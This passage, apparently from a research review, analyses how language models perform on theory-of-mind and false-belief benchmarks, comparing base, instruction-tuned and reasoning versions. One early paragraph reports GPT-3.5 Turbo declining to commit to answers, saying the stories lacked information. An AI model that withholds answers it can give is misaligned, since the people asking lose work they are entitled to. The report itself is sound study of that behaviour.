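Neither side had yet shown the models how to reason about a story before answering. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) did this with four OpenAI models in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. They used 16 short stories about beliefs from brain-imaging research, with one question about each, and ran every prompt 20 times. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and later puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are still under the dress. Another 16 stories, about things like photographs and maps, served as controls because these can be out of date without involving anyone's beliefs.

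The researchers tried a plain prompt, an instruction to think step by step, two worked examples with written-out reasoning, and the examples and instruction together, which worked best. The plain-prompt scores below are derived from the gains and differences they report.

| | Plain prompt | Worked examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | about 68% | no improvement |
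| text-davinci-003 | about 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 100% |

People scored 87%, but they had 18 seconds to read each story and saw the question on a new screen, so some of their errors may be memory lapses.

With the plain prompt, the one model without RLHF beat two of the three that had it. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last, mainly because it often replied that the story did not contain enough information, and the graders generally marked such answers wrong. On the photograph stories, by contrast, each newer model did better than the last. RLHF seems to have made GPT-3.5 Turbo more cautious, which lowered its score on belief questions but did not necessarily weaken its ability to infer beliefs. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* later found something similar when GPT models were asked to recognize a faux pas. Its follow-up tests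 traced the poor scores to a reluctance to commit to a conclusion rather than a failure to infer what the speaker knew.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the other three models to benefit from the examples. Their evidence includes only one model without RLHF, which was also the oldest of the four. Another problem is that the test had only 16 stories, so the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 amounts to fewer than two stories. Running the same prompt 20 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but is little help in predicting how the model would do on new stories.

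Their most useful experiment tested what the examples taught the models. They took six stories that text-davinci-003 had got wrong and four that GPT-4 had got wrong, and replaced the examples about beliefs with examples about photographs or the physical consequences of an event. Accuracy on the belief questions still rose. The examples therefore got the models to reason before answering, as reasoning models now do without examples, and didn't just give them a pattern of belief reasoning to copy.

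### Children and the cooperation hypothesis

The most explicit comparison of the two kinds of model is *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), from Leiden University. It compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned ones with 37 children aged 7–8 and 36 aged 9–10. The base models were Falcon-7B, LLaMA-30B, davinci and BLOOM. The tuned models included Falcon-7B-instruct, Google's Flan-T5 and PaLM 2, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

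The younger children took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, seven situations involving such things as lies, jokes and sarcasm. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The child taking the test has to say whether that is true and why the girl says it. The models also got rewritten versions, some with only the names and objects changed and others with an entirely new scenario. The older children took the Imposing Memory test, which has true-or-false questions about long stories. Some questions concern nested beliefs and intentions, and others concern only what happened.

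The researchers asked the tuned models much the same questions as the children, but gave the base models unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". On the Sally-Anne tests, they also gave the base models the correct location before asking for the reason, because the models' own answers often made no sense. For the Imposing Memory test, they added two solved examples.

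No base model reached the children's average score across all the tests, but several of the larger tuned models did, with GPT-4 well ahead. On first-order Sally-Anne questions, however, three of the four base models beat the children. The children scored only 0.45 out of 1 on these questions and 0.225 on second-order ones, probably because they had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them. On second-order questions in entirely new scenarios, even GPT-4 scored well below the children. On the Strange Stories, most tuned models came close to the children or beat them, and the new scenarios barely changed the larger ones' scores.

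Van Duijn and colleagues explain the gap by analogy with human evolution and childhood. Communication requires a willingness to coordinate with what others know and intend. Children who do this get what they want from a conversation and are less likely to be left out. Over a lifetime, and over many generations, these rewards favour people who are good at taking another person's perspective. They suggest that instruction tuning may similarly strengthen a model's ability to take a conversation partner's point of view, because it rewards cooperative answers and penalizes uncooperative ones. This fits an earlier argument by Sap and colleagues that ordinary text lacks feedback from a listener.

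### Cooperation or a better grasp of the format

Alternatively, tuned models may simply be better at recognizing what a test question asks for and giving an answer that the grader can mark. Van Duijn and colleagues partly accept this. They think that models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, that tuning teaches them to apply what they know, and that base models may understand the Strange Stories even though the test doesn't show it.

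If tuning strengthens perspective-taking, it should help more with questions about beliefs than with questions about facts. On ToMi, however, the tuned models improved mostly on factual questions about where the object was. The base models in the Leiden study also scored below the children on the Imposing Memory questions that ask only what happened, although those stories may have been too long for the models.

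If tuning mostly teaches the format, a few solved examples should do much the same for a base model. The results of Sap and colleagues fit this closely. With examples, davinci, an older base model, reached up to 60% on ToMi's belief questions, matching GPT-4 without examples, and 90–100% on the factual ones. On SocialIQa, davinci scored 45% without examples and 55% with 35 of them. text-davinci-003, a tuned model built on a newer base model, scored 55% without any. All three SocialIQa scores are based on answer probabilities. The examples may have taught davinci more than the format, since they were always of the same type as the question. Even so, the team reports similar SocialIQa results with InstructGPT, a tuned model, in place of davinci.

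The test format does not always favour the tuned model. Text-davinci-003 did poorly on the Sally-Anne tests in the Leiden study, and van Duijn and colleagues attribute the contrast with Kosinski's results to wording: they asked open questions, whereas Kosinski had the model finish a sentence. Although text-davinci-003 was trained on human feedback, it apparently did better with sentence completion, the format that suits base models.

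The cooperation hypothesis is about rewards, so the effect it predicts should be clearest between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, where OpenAI added RLHF. The newer model scored 2 points higher on ToMi and solved 8 of Kosinski's 40 tasks, up from 2. On the brain-imaging stories, text-davinci-003 scored about 5 points lower than text-davinci-002 with a plain prompt but about 15 points higher with worked examples. If RLHF had improved perspective-taking, the gains should have been more consistent.

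The Leiden study has one clear pair, Falcon-7B and its instruct version, and it gives the hypothesis little support. On second-order Sally-Anne questions in new scenarios, the base version scored above the children, while the instruct version failed every question. But the base version was the only model that never scored above the children on any of the Strange Stories. Both models are small, and a few lucky answers could account for either result. The rest of the base group was at a disadvantage unrelated to tuning, since davinci and BLOOM were older than GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and had different training data. Comparing the two groups' averages therefore cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effects of model age and training data.

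On this evidence, the format explanation accounts for more of the early gains than the cooperation hypothesis does. It does not explain every difference in scores, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had both been trained to answer questions and still differed widely on Kosinski's tasks. Researchers have since tested the cooperation hypothesis on open models at each stage of training, and have compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 in games.

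### Newer pairs of models

Nobody can repeat the early comparisons with the same models. OpenAI shut down davinci and all three text-davinci models on January 4, 2024, according to a company email that a customer posted under the title *Old models are already gone*. OpenAI still lists a model called "davinci-002", but describes it as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models. Anyone who used it to check the text-davinci-002 results in the table above would therefore be testing a base model instead of the tuned model used in these studies.

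It is hard to find work from 2025 and 2026 that reports ToMi, BigToM, OpenToM, FANToM or Hi-ToM scores for both the base and instruct versions of the same model, even though developers such as Meta and Alibaba release both openly. *OSCToM* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3% on ToMi, 67.8% on Hi-ToM, 86.0% on BigToM and 66.0% on FANToM, but its baselines do not include the instruct version. These figures need some caution because the same paper reports a gain of 378 percentage points on FANToM, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

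If a paper tests only the base or only the instruction-tuned version of a model, the missing score can't safely be taken from another paper. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports 33.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on a version of Hi-ToM rewritten in the first person, about half the score in *OSCToM*. The rewriting, the prompts or the version of the model may explain some of the difference. The 33.5% is in a column headed "Base", but that column also includes GPT-4o, a chat model, so "Base" there means only that the researchers had not yet applied their own methods.

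Training studies often can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning because they start with models whose scores already include it. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), for example, trains five Qwen2.5 instruct models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on questions about nested beliefs.

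## Belief tests on open models at each stage of training

Open models allow the missing comparison between a base model and its tuned version. The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its OLMo models, called checkpoints, saved at intervals during pretraining and after each later stage. Three studies from 2026 gave OLMo 2 and other open models the same 192 passages and scored every model by probability. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 therefore share the same pretraining, test wording and scoring method.

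### The 192 passages

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote the passages for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, which compares people with GPT-3. They made 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. In one scenario, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge, and David either sees her do it or misses it. The last sentence has either an explicit cue ("David thinks the wine is in the") or an implicit one ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The versions also vary which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, and every passage mentions each location twice.

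This balance means that simple rules score 50% overall, though they do very differently on the four kinds of passage.

| Rule | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the real location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the location mentioned last | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the starting location after "thinks" and the real one after "goes to get" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

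Several models turn out to lean towards the rule in the bottom row, which depends only on the verb and ignores what David saw.

The human baseline is 82.7% after exclusions and would be 55.8% without them. Each of 1,156 online participants read one passage and filled in the last word. Trott and colleagues (2022) then excluded 513 people who could not say where the object had been at the start or the end, along with a few others. The filter is reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to those two questions named neither location, but it removes people who lost track of the facts, and the models' answers were not filtered this way. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which scored 74.5%, would have failed the same check on 14% of the passages.

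OLMo 2 was probably not trained on the test passages. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, 2026) searched for them in the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They found links to the project's web pages but not the passages, and no exact matches in the examples used for later training. They did not search sources that seemed unlikely to contain the test, such as code and academic papers. The models were surely trained on other Sally-Anne stories, though, so the format is familiar even if the passages are new.

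### Forty-one models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the test to 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They first checked whether each model's log-odds differed reliably between the true-belief and false-belief versions, and 14 models passed. This is probably an undercount, because with only 12 scenarios, a model that is weakly sensitive to beliefs could easily fail. The team also ran seven more models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, through a hosted service, and all seven passed.

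The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B had the top scores. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average. Instruction tuning made no reliable difference after controlling for model size and the amount of training text.

That result is weaker evidence against an effect of instruction tuning than it seems. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. Some of this gap comes from Pythia, which scores poorly and has no tuned versions. But the regression treated the 41 models as separate cases. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would have been a better way to detect a modest effect.

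The sentence-completion format may also have lowered the tuned models' scores. When Trott and colleagues (2026) gave them the same passages as questions in a chat, their average rose from 59.4% to 62%, though the best models did not improve. A mismatch in format therefore lowers a typical tuned model's score on this test by 2 or 3 points, much less than some of the format effects in the earlier studies of OpenAI's models.

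### When belief tracking appears in pretraining

Neither a large model nor a large amount of training text is enough by itself to produce high scores. In the comparison by Rivière and colleagues, the largest Pythia, with 12 billion parameters but only about 300 billion tokens of training text, stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2, with 1 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, barely improved. The two families were also trained on different kinds of text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the amount.

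The checkpoints of a single model are better evidence on that point. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared OLMo 2 7B's progress on the belief test with its progress on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The model passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to beat chance on the belief test by one figure in the paper, and about 500 billion by another. Pythia's training ended at roughly the point where OLMo 2 7B began to beat chance, so the 12-billion-parameter Pythia might have improved with more training.

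By either figure, OLMo 2 7B needed thousands of times as much language as a child hears by the age of ten. Trott and colleagues (2022) cite estimates of 30 to 110 million words by that age, and most children pass false-belief tests well before then.

The models also retained the grammar they had learned, while their scores on the belief test kept rising and falling. In OLMo 2 13B, the largest changes came near the end of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues found that its accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" suddenly rose, while its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell. In both cases, the model shifted towards favouring the starting location. This could happen without the model getting better at tracking what David saw, if it became more likely to assume that characters are wrong. Working out how much of the change comes from that assumption requires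 the scores on all four types of passage.

Rivière and colleagues tested the 13B model on the plain facts of the stories by asking it to complete sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". Its accuracy on where the object had been and who moved it generally rose before its accuracy on beliefs. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events, but one skill can precede another without supporting it.

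### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report scores for four OLMo 2 models at the end of the main phase of pretraining, before any tuning. Each score is a percentage based on 48 passages.

| OLMo 2 base model | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 7B | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
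| 13B | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 32B | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

With "thinks", the 13B model answers nearly all the false-belief passages correctly (first column), but it usually gives the same answer when David has watched the wine being moved, where that answer is wrong (second column). With "goes to get", the model does better on true beliefs than on false ones. All three studies found this crossover, in which "thinks" raises scores on false-belief passages and lowers them on true-belief ones.

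The table also shows how much each model's choices depend on what David saw. Scoring includes only two locations, so every error on a true-belief passage is a choice of the starting location. After "thinks", the 13B model chose the starting location in 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of true-belief passages, a difference of 13 points. After "goes to get", it did so in 54% and 10%, a difference of 44 points. For the 32B model, the differences are 33 and 58 points. Both models' choices therefore depend more on David's knowledge when the sentence does not mention his thoughts. Trott and colleagues (2022) found the same in text-davinci-002.

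The human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points, averaged over the two cues. The same average is 46 points for the 32B model, 28 for the 13B, 15 for the 7B and 3 for the 1B. Larger models track David's knowledge better, even though their true-belief scores are often lower.

(The 13B model's four scores average 64%, while Trott and colleagues (2026) place its base version among the models at or near 74.5%. They tested the finished base model, which had been through a further, shorter phase of pretraining, and the two teams calculate the probability of a word slightly differently. Small differences between papers on this test therefore mean little, even for the same model.)

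The way English speakers use "knows" and "thinks" may explain the crossover. If Marta knows that the wine is in the fridge and that David saw her put it there, she would normally say "David knows it's in the fridge". Saying "David thinks it's in the fridge" hints that he may be wrong, a hint that linguists call an anti-presupposition. Text on the web presumably contains many sentences where "thinks" introduces a mistaken belief, and a model trained to predict text would learn the association.

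Trott and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human answers and found that people also named the starting location more often after "thinks". The size of this effect was close to the median for the 41 models. However, what David saw affected people's answers more than those of any model. The models' sensitivity to the verb is therefore normal for a reader of English, but their sensitivity to the story is too weak to outweigh it.

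To test whether the verb causes the shift, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. The team took pairs of passages that differed only in the final cue, recorded the vector at the last word of each, and subtracted the "goes to get" vector from the "thinks" vector. They call the average difference the "think" vector. They then added it to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed a scenario they had not used to calculate the vector.

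The effects were strongest in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to passages with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, much as writing "thinks" would have done. Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" had the opposite effect. Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already had "thinks" lowered a near-perfect score, perhaps because pushing the model further in the same direction disrupted it. The experiment shows that some difference between the two endings drives the answers. The verb may not be the only difference that matters, because "goes to get the wine from the" also describes an action, and the team tried only these two phrasings.

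The hint also leads OLMo 2 13B to the wrong answer about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is. Rivière and colleagues changed the name in the final sentence to make it "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The base model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge, and favoured the garage more strongly when David had been away. When asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

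These errors are hard to explain if the model works out David's belief from a coherent picture of events. A person who can say that David is mistaken should be able to say who put the wine where. The evidence would be stronger if people had responded to the same altered passages, because "Marta thinks" is an odd phrase for someone who has just moved the wine and might mislead some human readers too.

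### What instruction tuning changes

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base, instruct and reasoning versions of 17 models from six families. They used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a model or passage changes the log-odds of a correct answer. These log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and they differ from the log-odds that compare two locations.

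For instruct models, the estimated effect is 0.33 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.33, or about 1.39. Tuning would raise a base model's accuracy from 50% to 58% (interval 52% to 64%), or from 80% to about 85%.

The gain that Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe as overall probably applies to only one kind of passage. Their regression lets the effect of tuning vary with the type of passage, and the headline figure in such a regression usually describes a single reference type, which here seems to be false-belief passages with "thinks". The paper also reports that implicit cues lower the log-odds by 1.11, yet the OLMo 2 scores in the table above average slightly higher with the implicit cue "goes to get" (64%) than with "thinks" (59%). The figure of 1.11 makes sense only for false-belief passages.

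On this reading, tuning helps most with "goes to get". The regression gives an additional 0.37 for false-belief passages with that cue, which brings the total gain to 0.70, enough to take a model from 50% to 67%. This makes the crossover milder. Rivière and colleagues found the same in OLMo 2 13B, where SFT and DPO clearly improved accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" and left accuracy with "thinks" almost unchanged. Gains with "goes to get" are the most informative because the verb doesn't help the model, which has to set aside the real location.

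If the gain came only from models naming the starting location more often, true-belief scores should fall. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that after tuning, these scores fell sharply in the 32B OLMo 2 model and also fell in the 1B model with the phrase "goes to get", but changed little in the 7B and 13B models. The 13B model's gain therefore looks like better tracking of what David saw, while the changes in the 1B and 32B models look more like a shift in bias.

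This also helps explain why Trott and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of tuning. They compared accuracy over all 192 passages, where gains on false beliefs and losses on true beliefs partly cancel out. These results give only limited support to the cooperation hypothesis of van Duijn, who worked on both Leiden studies, because a model that had become better at taking another person's perspective should improve on both true and false beliefs.

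### Whether tuning adds an ability or brings one out

A different test produced a much larger gap between base and tuned models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested second-order beliefs about colours. In one item, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruct version 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the cup's real colour.

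Steele and colleagues argue that a problem with the format could not produce such a jump. But they also report that the instruct model scores near chance (50%) when completing the sentence as plain text, and does well only when given the same item as a chat message. If the 94% was measured in the chat format, as seems likely, then about half of the 85-point gap reflects the format used to test the tuned model.

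Their next experiment suggests that the base model could already do much of the task. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt hardly helped, and the 7B base model still scored only 11%. The team then wrote a prompt that split the question into two steps, first what Ben believes and then how Anna sees Ben's belief, without saying how to choose the answer. With this prompt, the 7B and 14B base models answered correctly at least 99% of the time.

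The prompt breaks the second-order question into steps, which is arguably the hard part, but a model that could do neither step could not have used the breakdown. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models can combine the two beliefs but don't do so unprompted. They also found that, for first-order beliefs, the base and instruct versions store the believed colour in essentially the same part of their internal activity. Both findings fit the view that tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, at least on these short and very uniform items.

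### Reasoning models tested without reasoning

The regression by Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimates a larger effect for reasoning models than for instruct models, at 0.74 with an interval from 0.10 to 1.39. An effect of 0.74 would raise a base model from 50% to 68%, and the interval corresponds to a range of 52% to 80%. The interval is wide because the sample included reasoning versions of only OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, in two sizes each.

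If 0.74 again refers to false-belief passages with "thinks", the reasoning models improve on the base models only where the verb already points to the right answer. The estimate is 1.09 lower for false-belief passages with "goes to get" and 0.93 lower for true-belief passages with "thinks", which puts the reasoning models 0.35 and 0.19 below the base models. Neither shortfall is large enough to be confident that reasoning training made the models worse. There is clearer evidence that it widened the gap between the two cues.

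If a model is right on 80% of false-belief passages with "thinks", the regression predicts that with "goes to get" a base model would be right on about 57%, an instruct model on 66% and a reasoning model on 31%. Instruction tuning thus weakens the crossover, while reasoning training strengthens it considerably.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues stress that these effects are cumulative. The estimate for reasoning models covers all training after pretraining, and that training differs between models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think models in that family went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Llama 3's instruct models had SFT and DPO, while the instruct version of K2-V2, another model in the sample, had only SFT. OLMo 2's final instruct models also had some RLVR, although they are not generally considered reasoning models.

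Subtracting the instruct effect from the reasoning effect does not isolate reasoning training either. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the 7B OLMo 3 Think model used about 2.3 million examples with chains of thought written by two other reasoning models. The 7B Instruct model started from the result of that stage and then trained on answers with the reasoning removed. So in this family, the instruct model had already learned from chains of thought, and the reasoning model is not an instruct model with an extra stage added.

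The most important limit is that probability scoring did not let the reasoning models reason before answering. The result of Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore shows only how the training changed the models' immediate predictions. A model trained to work through a problem before answering depends less on its first guess, and a chain of thought that noted what David saw might correct for the verb's influence. It might also fail to do so, since OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini make true-belief errors even though they reason before they answer.

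## Reasoning models compared with non-reasoning models

Reasoning models usually score higher on theory-of-mind tests than non-reasoning models that answer immediately. The gap shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when researchers prompt the non-reasoning models to think step by step. Researchers who choose different baselines can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded that training a model to reason about mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, took scores from the same table as evidence that reasoning models do better.

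### Scores on four benchmarks

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested four non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B) and six reasoning models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview, and OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini.

Three of the benchmarks were ParaphrasedToMi, FANToM and the filtered version of BigToM. In the fourth, MMToM-QA, a person searches for something at home, and the questions are about what the person believes and what they are looking for. MMToM-QA normally includes video, but the team used only the text. They also replaced the names of objects and places with letters, because some of the original combinations were implausible.

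The percentages below are for models without a chain-of-thought prompt, with o1 and o3-mini at their medium reasoning setting.

| Model | ParaphrasedToMi | BigToM | FANToM, all-correct | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| o1 | 70.8 | 98.8 | 30.2 | 76.0 |
| o3-mini | 64.5 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| QwQ | 58.8 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |

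BigToM is too easy to separate these models. FANToM separates them most, but its scores seem to be based on few conversations. The lowest score above zero, 1.9%, matches one correct set out of 53, and the other scores also fit a sample of 50 to 60 sets. At that sample size, o1's 30.2% has a standard error of about 6 points. R1's 8-point lead over o1 could easily be chance, but o1's 19-point lead over GPT-4o probably is not.

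Reasoning training did not ensure a good FANToM score. R1, o1 and o1-preview (44.4%) did well, but QwQ got no question set entirely right and o3-mini apparently got one, which is no better than Llama, Gemini and Qwen 2.5 did without such training.

On MMToM-QA, o1 beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on both types of question, with 94.1% against 74.5% on beliefs and 60.2% against 39.8% on goals. But R1 scored below GPT-4o overall, and its 24.5% on goals was the lowest of any model. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a typical mistake on the goal questions when they read the output of their own method. If a person kept coming across an object without taking it, models often answered that the person wanted that object, while most people would conclude the opposite.

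None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested R1 but not DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, and OpenAI has not said how closely o1 is related to GPT-4o. Some of the score gaps may therefore come from differences in pretraining.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

On ParaphrasedToMi, o1 and o1-preview scored between 96% and 100% on false-belief questions but between 36% and 49% on true-belief ones, depending on the version and the reasoning setting. True-belief questions ought to be easier, and guessing would give about 50%. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 99.5% on false-belief questions and 28.5% on true-belief ones. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones.

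The average score obscures these tendencies, which are easier to see in how often each model names the object's original container. That answer is right if the character missed the move and wrong if the character saw it. The figures below assume that every wrong answer names the other container.

| Model | Original container, character missed the move | Original container, character saw it | Difference |
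|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 19.5% | 19 points |
| o1 | 96% | 54.5% | 41.5 points |
| o3-mini | 90.5% | 61.5% | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 40.5% | 36.5 points |
| QwQ | 27.5% | 10% | 17.5 points |

In both kinds of story, o1 is much more likely than GPT-4o to name the original container, but its answers also depend about twice as much on what the character saw. It therefore tracks beliefs better than GPT-4o, and its poor true-belief score comes from a strong bias towards answers that treat the character as mistaken. QwQ has the opposite bias, like the non-reasoning models, and its answers depend no more than GPT-4o's on what the character saw.

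Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest studying how reinforcement learning affects this trade-off. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because GPT-4, a non-reasoning model, shifted in the same direction on the original ToMi when Wilf and colleagues prompted it for a chain of thought. By the calculation above, the difference for GPT-4 rose from about 16 to 36 points, while its true-belief score fell. Writing out the reasoning seems to be enough to produce both effects.

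One possible reason is that models recognize the test. De Haan and colleagues found chains of thought in which reasoning models identified a story as a classic false-belief test, which may lead them to expect a character to be wrong. Another possible reason is that the stories are unclear. ToMi stories often don't specify who could see what, and ParaphrasedToMi describes the actions even less directly. A model that checks whether a character saw the move may decide there is no evidence of it in the story and answer with the original container, while a model that just names the real location gets the same question right.

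The BigToM scores support the second explanation. BigToM also includes true-belief questions, and its stories state whether the character noticed the change. If o1 generally assumed that characters were wrong, it could hardly have scored 98.8%. The evidence would be better if people had also answered the ParaphrasedToMi questions, because their responses would show how many of the true-belief answers a careful reader disputes.

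R1 has trouble with false beliefs in a different kind of test, where the user states a belief, such as "I believe that humans only use 10% of our brain", and the model has to acknowledge that the user believes it. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the stated belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, while R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the user instead. This looks more like a failure to answer the question than a failure to infer a belief, because the user has already stated the belief. Still, R1 does not assume in every setting that people are mistaken, or at least does not always say so when asked what they believe.

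### Thought-tracing

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran these comparisons to test their own method, thought-tracing, in which an ordinary model follows one character through a story. The method borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique for estimating something hidden from a series of observations. At each step of the story, the model works out what the character can perceive, then writes several hypotheses in plain language about what the character thinks. Each hypothesis has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicts what the character does next. Suppose two hypotheses about where Ana thinks the milk is, the fridge or the cupboard, start with equal weights. Ana then opens the cupboard. The model assigns this action a probability of 10% if she thinks the milk is in the fridge and 60% if she thinks it is in the cupboard, so the new weights are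 in the ratio 0.1 to 0.6, or about 14% and 86%. The hypotheses carry forward to the next step, and the model finally answers the question using this record of the character's thoughts. The model is not given the question until tracing is finished, and the method needs no answer key.

Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score on ParaphrasedToMi from 59.5% to 76%, and the model generated fewer tokens than R1 or o1 at its medium setting. Most of the gain came from asking what the character could perceive. Removing that step lowered the score by 16.2 points, almost to its original level, while removing the weights lowered it by only 4.2. On FANToM, GPT-4o's score fell by 17 points without the perception step and did not fall without the weights.

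GPT-4o could therefore work out what a character perceived, but did not reliably do so unless prompted, much like the base models that Steele and colleagues tested with a two-step prompt. A fair comparison would also prompt reasoning models to check what each character saw, since they might benefit too.

### Pairs of related models

Gong and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. The Qwen3 pairs are the most closely matched, because both modes use the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model but differ in their later training. The OpenAI models share a developer, but what else they have in common is not public. Each table cell gives the non-reasoning score first.

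| Non-reasoning → reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

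The reasoning model scores higher than the non-reasoning model in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, it scores higher in two pairs and lower in three, with differences of up to 14.5 points in either direction.

On ToMBench, the clearest gains are on questions about beliefs. R1 scored 90.2% on these, compared with 81.2% for V3, and Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3% with thinking on. On questions about intentions, o4-mini and the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, although Gong and colleagues also describe a consistent advantage for reasoning models on these questions. On desires, the reasoning model scored higher in three pairings and lower in two.

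One of ToMATO's sample questions does not fit well with the explanation that reasoning models lose on this benchmark because conversations and feelings are too vague for step-by-step reasoning. Liam tells his friend Ethan that he can see something is bothering Ethan, and the model has to say how Liam feels at that moment. Three of the four options refer to things Liam learns only later, such as Ethan's money problems, or to Ethan finally opening up. A reader who keeps track of when Liam found out can eliminate all three, and a reasoning model should be good at this kind of tracking.

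Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-8B's scores mostly on second-order questions. Its second-order score fell from 59.5% to 49.3% for beliefs and from 66.0% to 51.8% for intentions, while its first-order score for beliefs stayed at about 72%. Unlike Qwen3-8B, R1 also did worse on first-order beliefs, scoring 3.7 points below V3. The other gaps on ToMATO are small, and o3 scored only half a point below GPT-4o, which is best treated as a tie.

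### Results by order of belief

Average scores on Hi-ToM combine gains on easy questions with losses on hard ones. The percentages below are consistent with 240 questions at each order, which would give a score near 50% a standard error of about 3 points.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| o3 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
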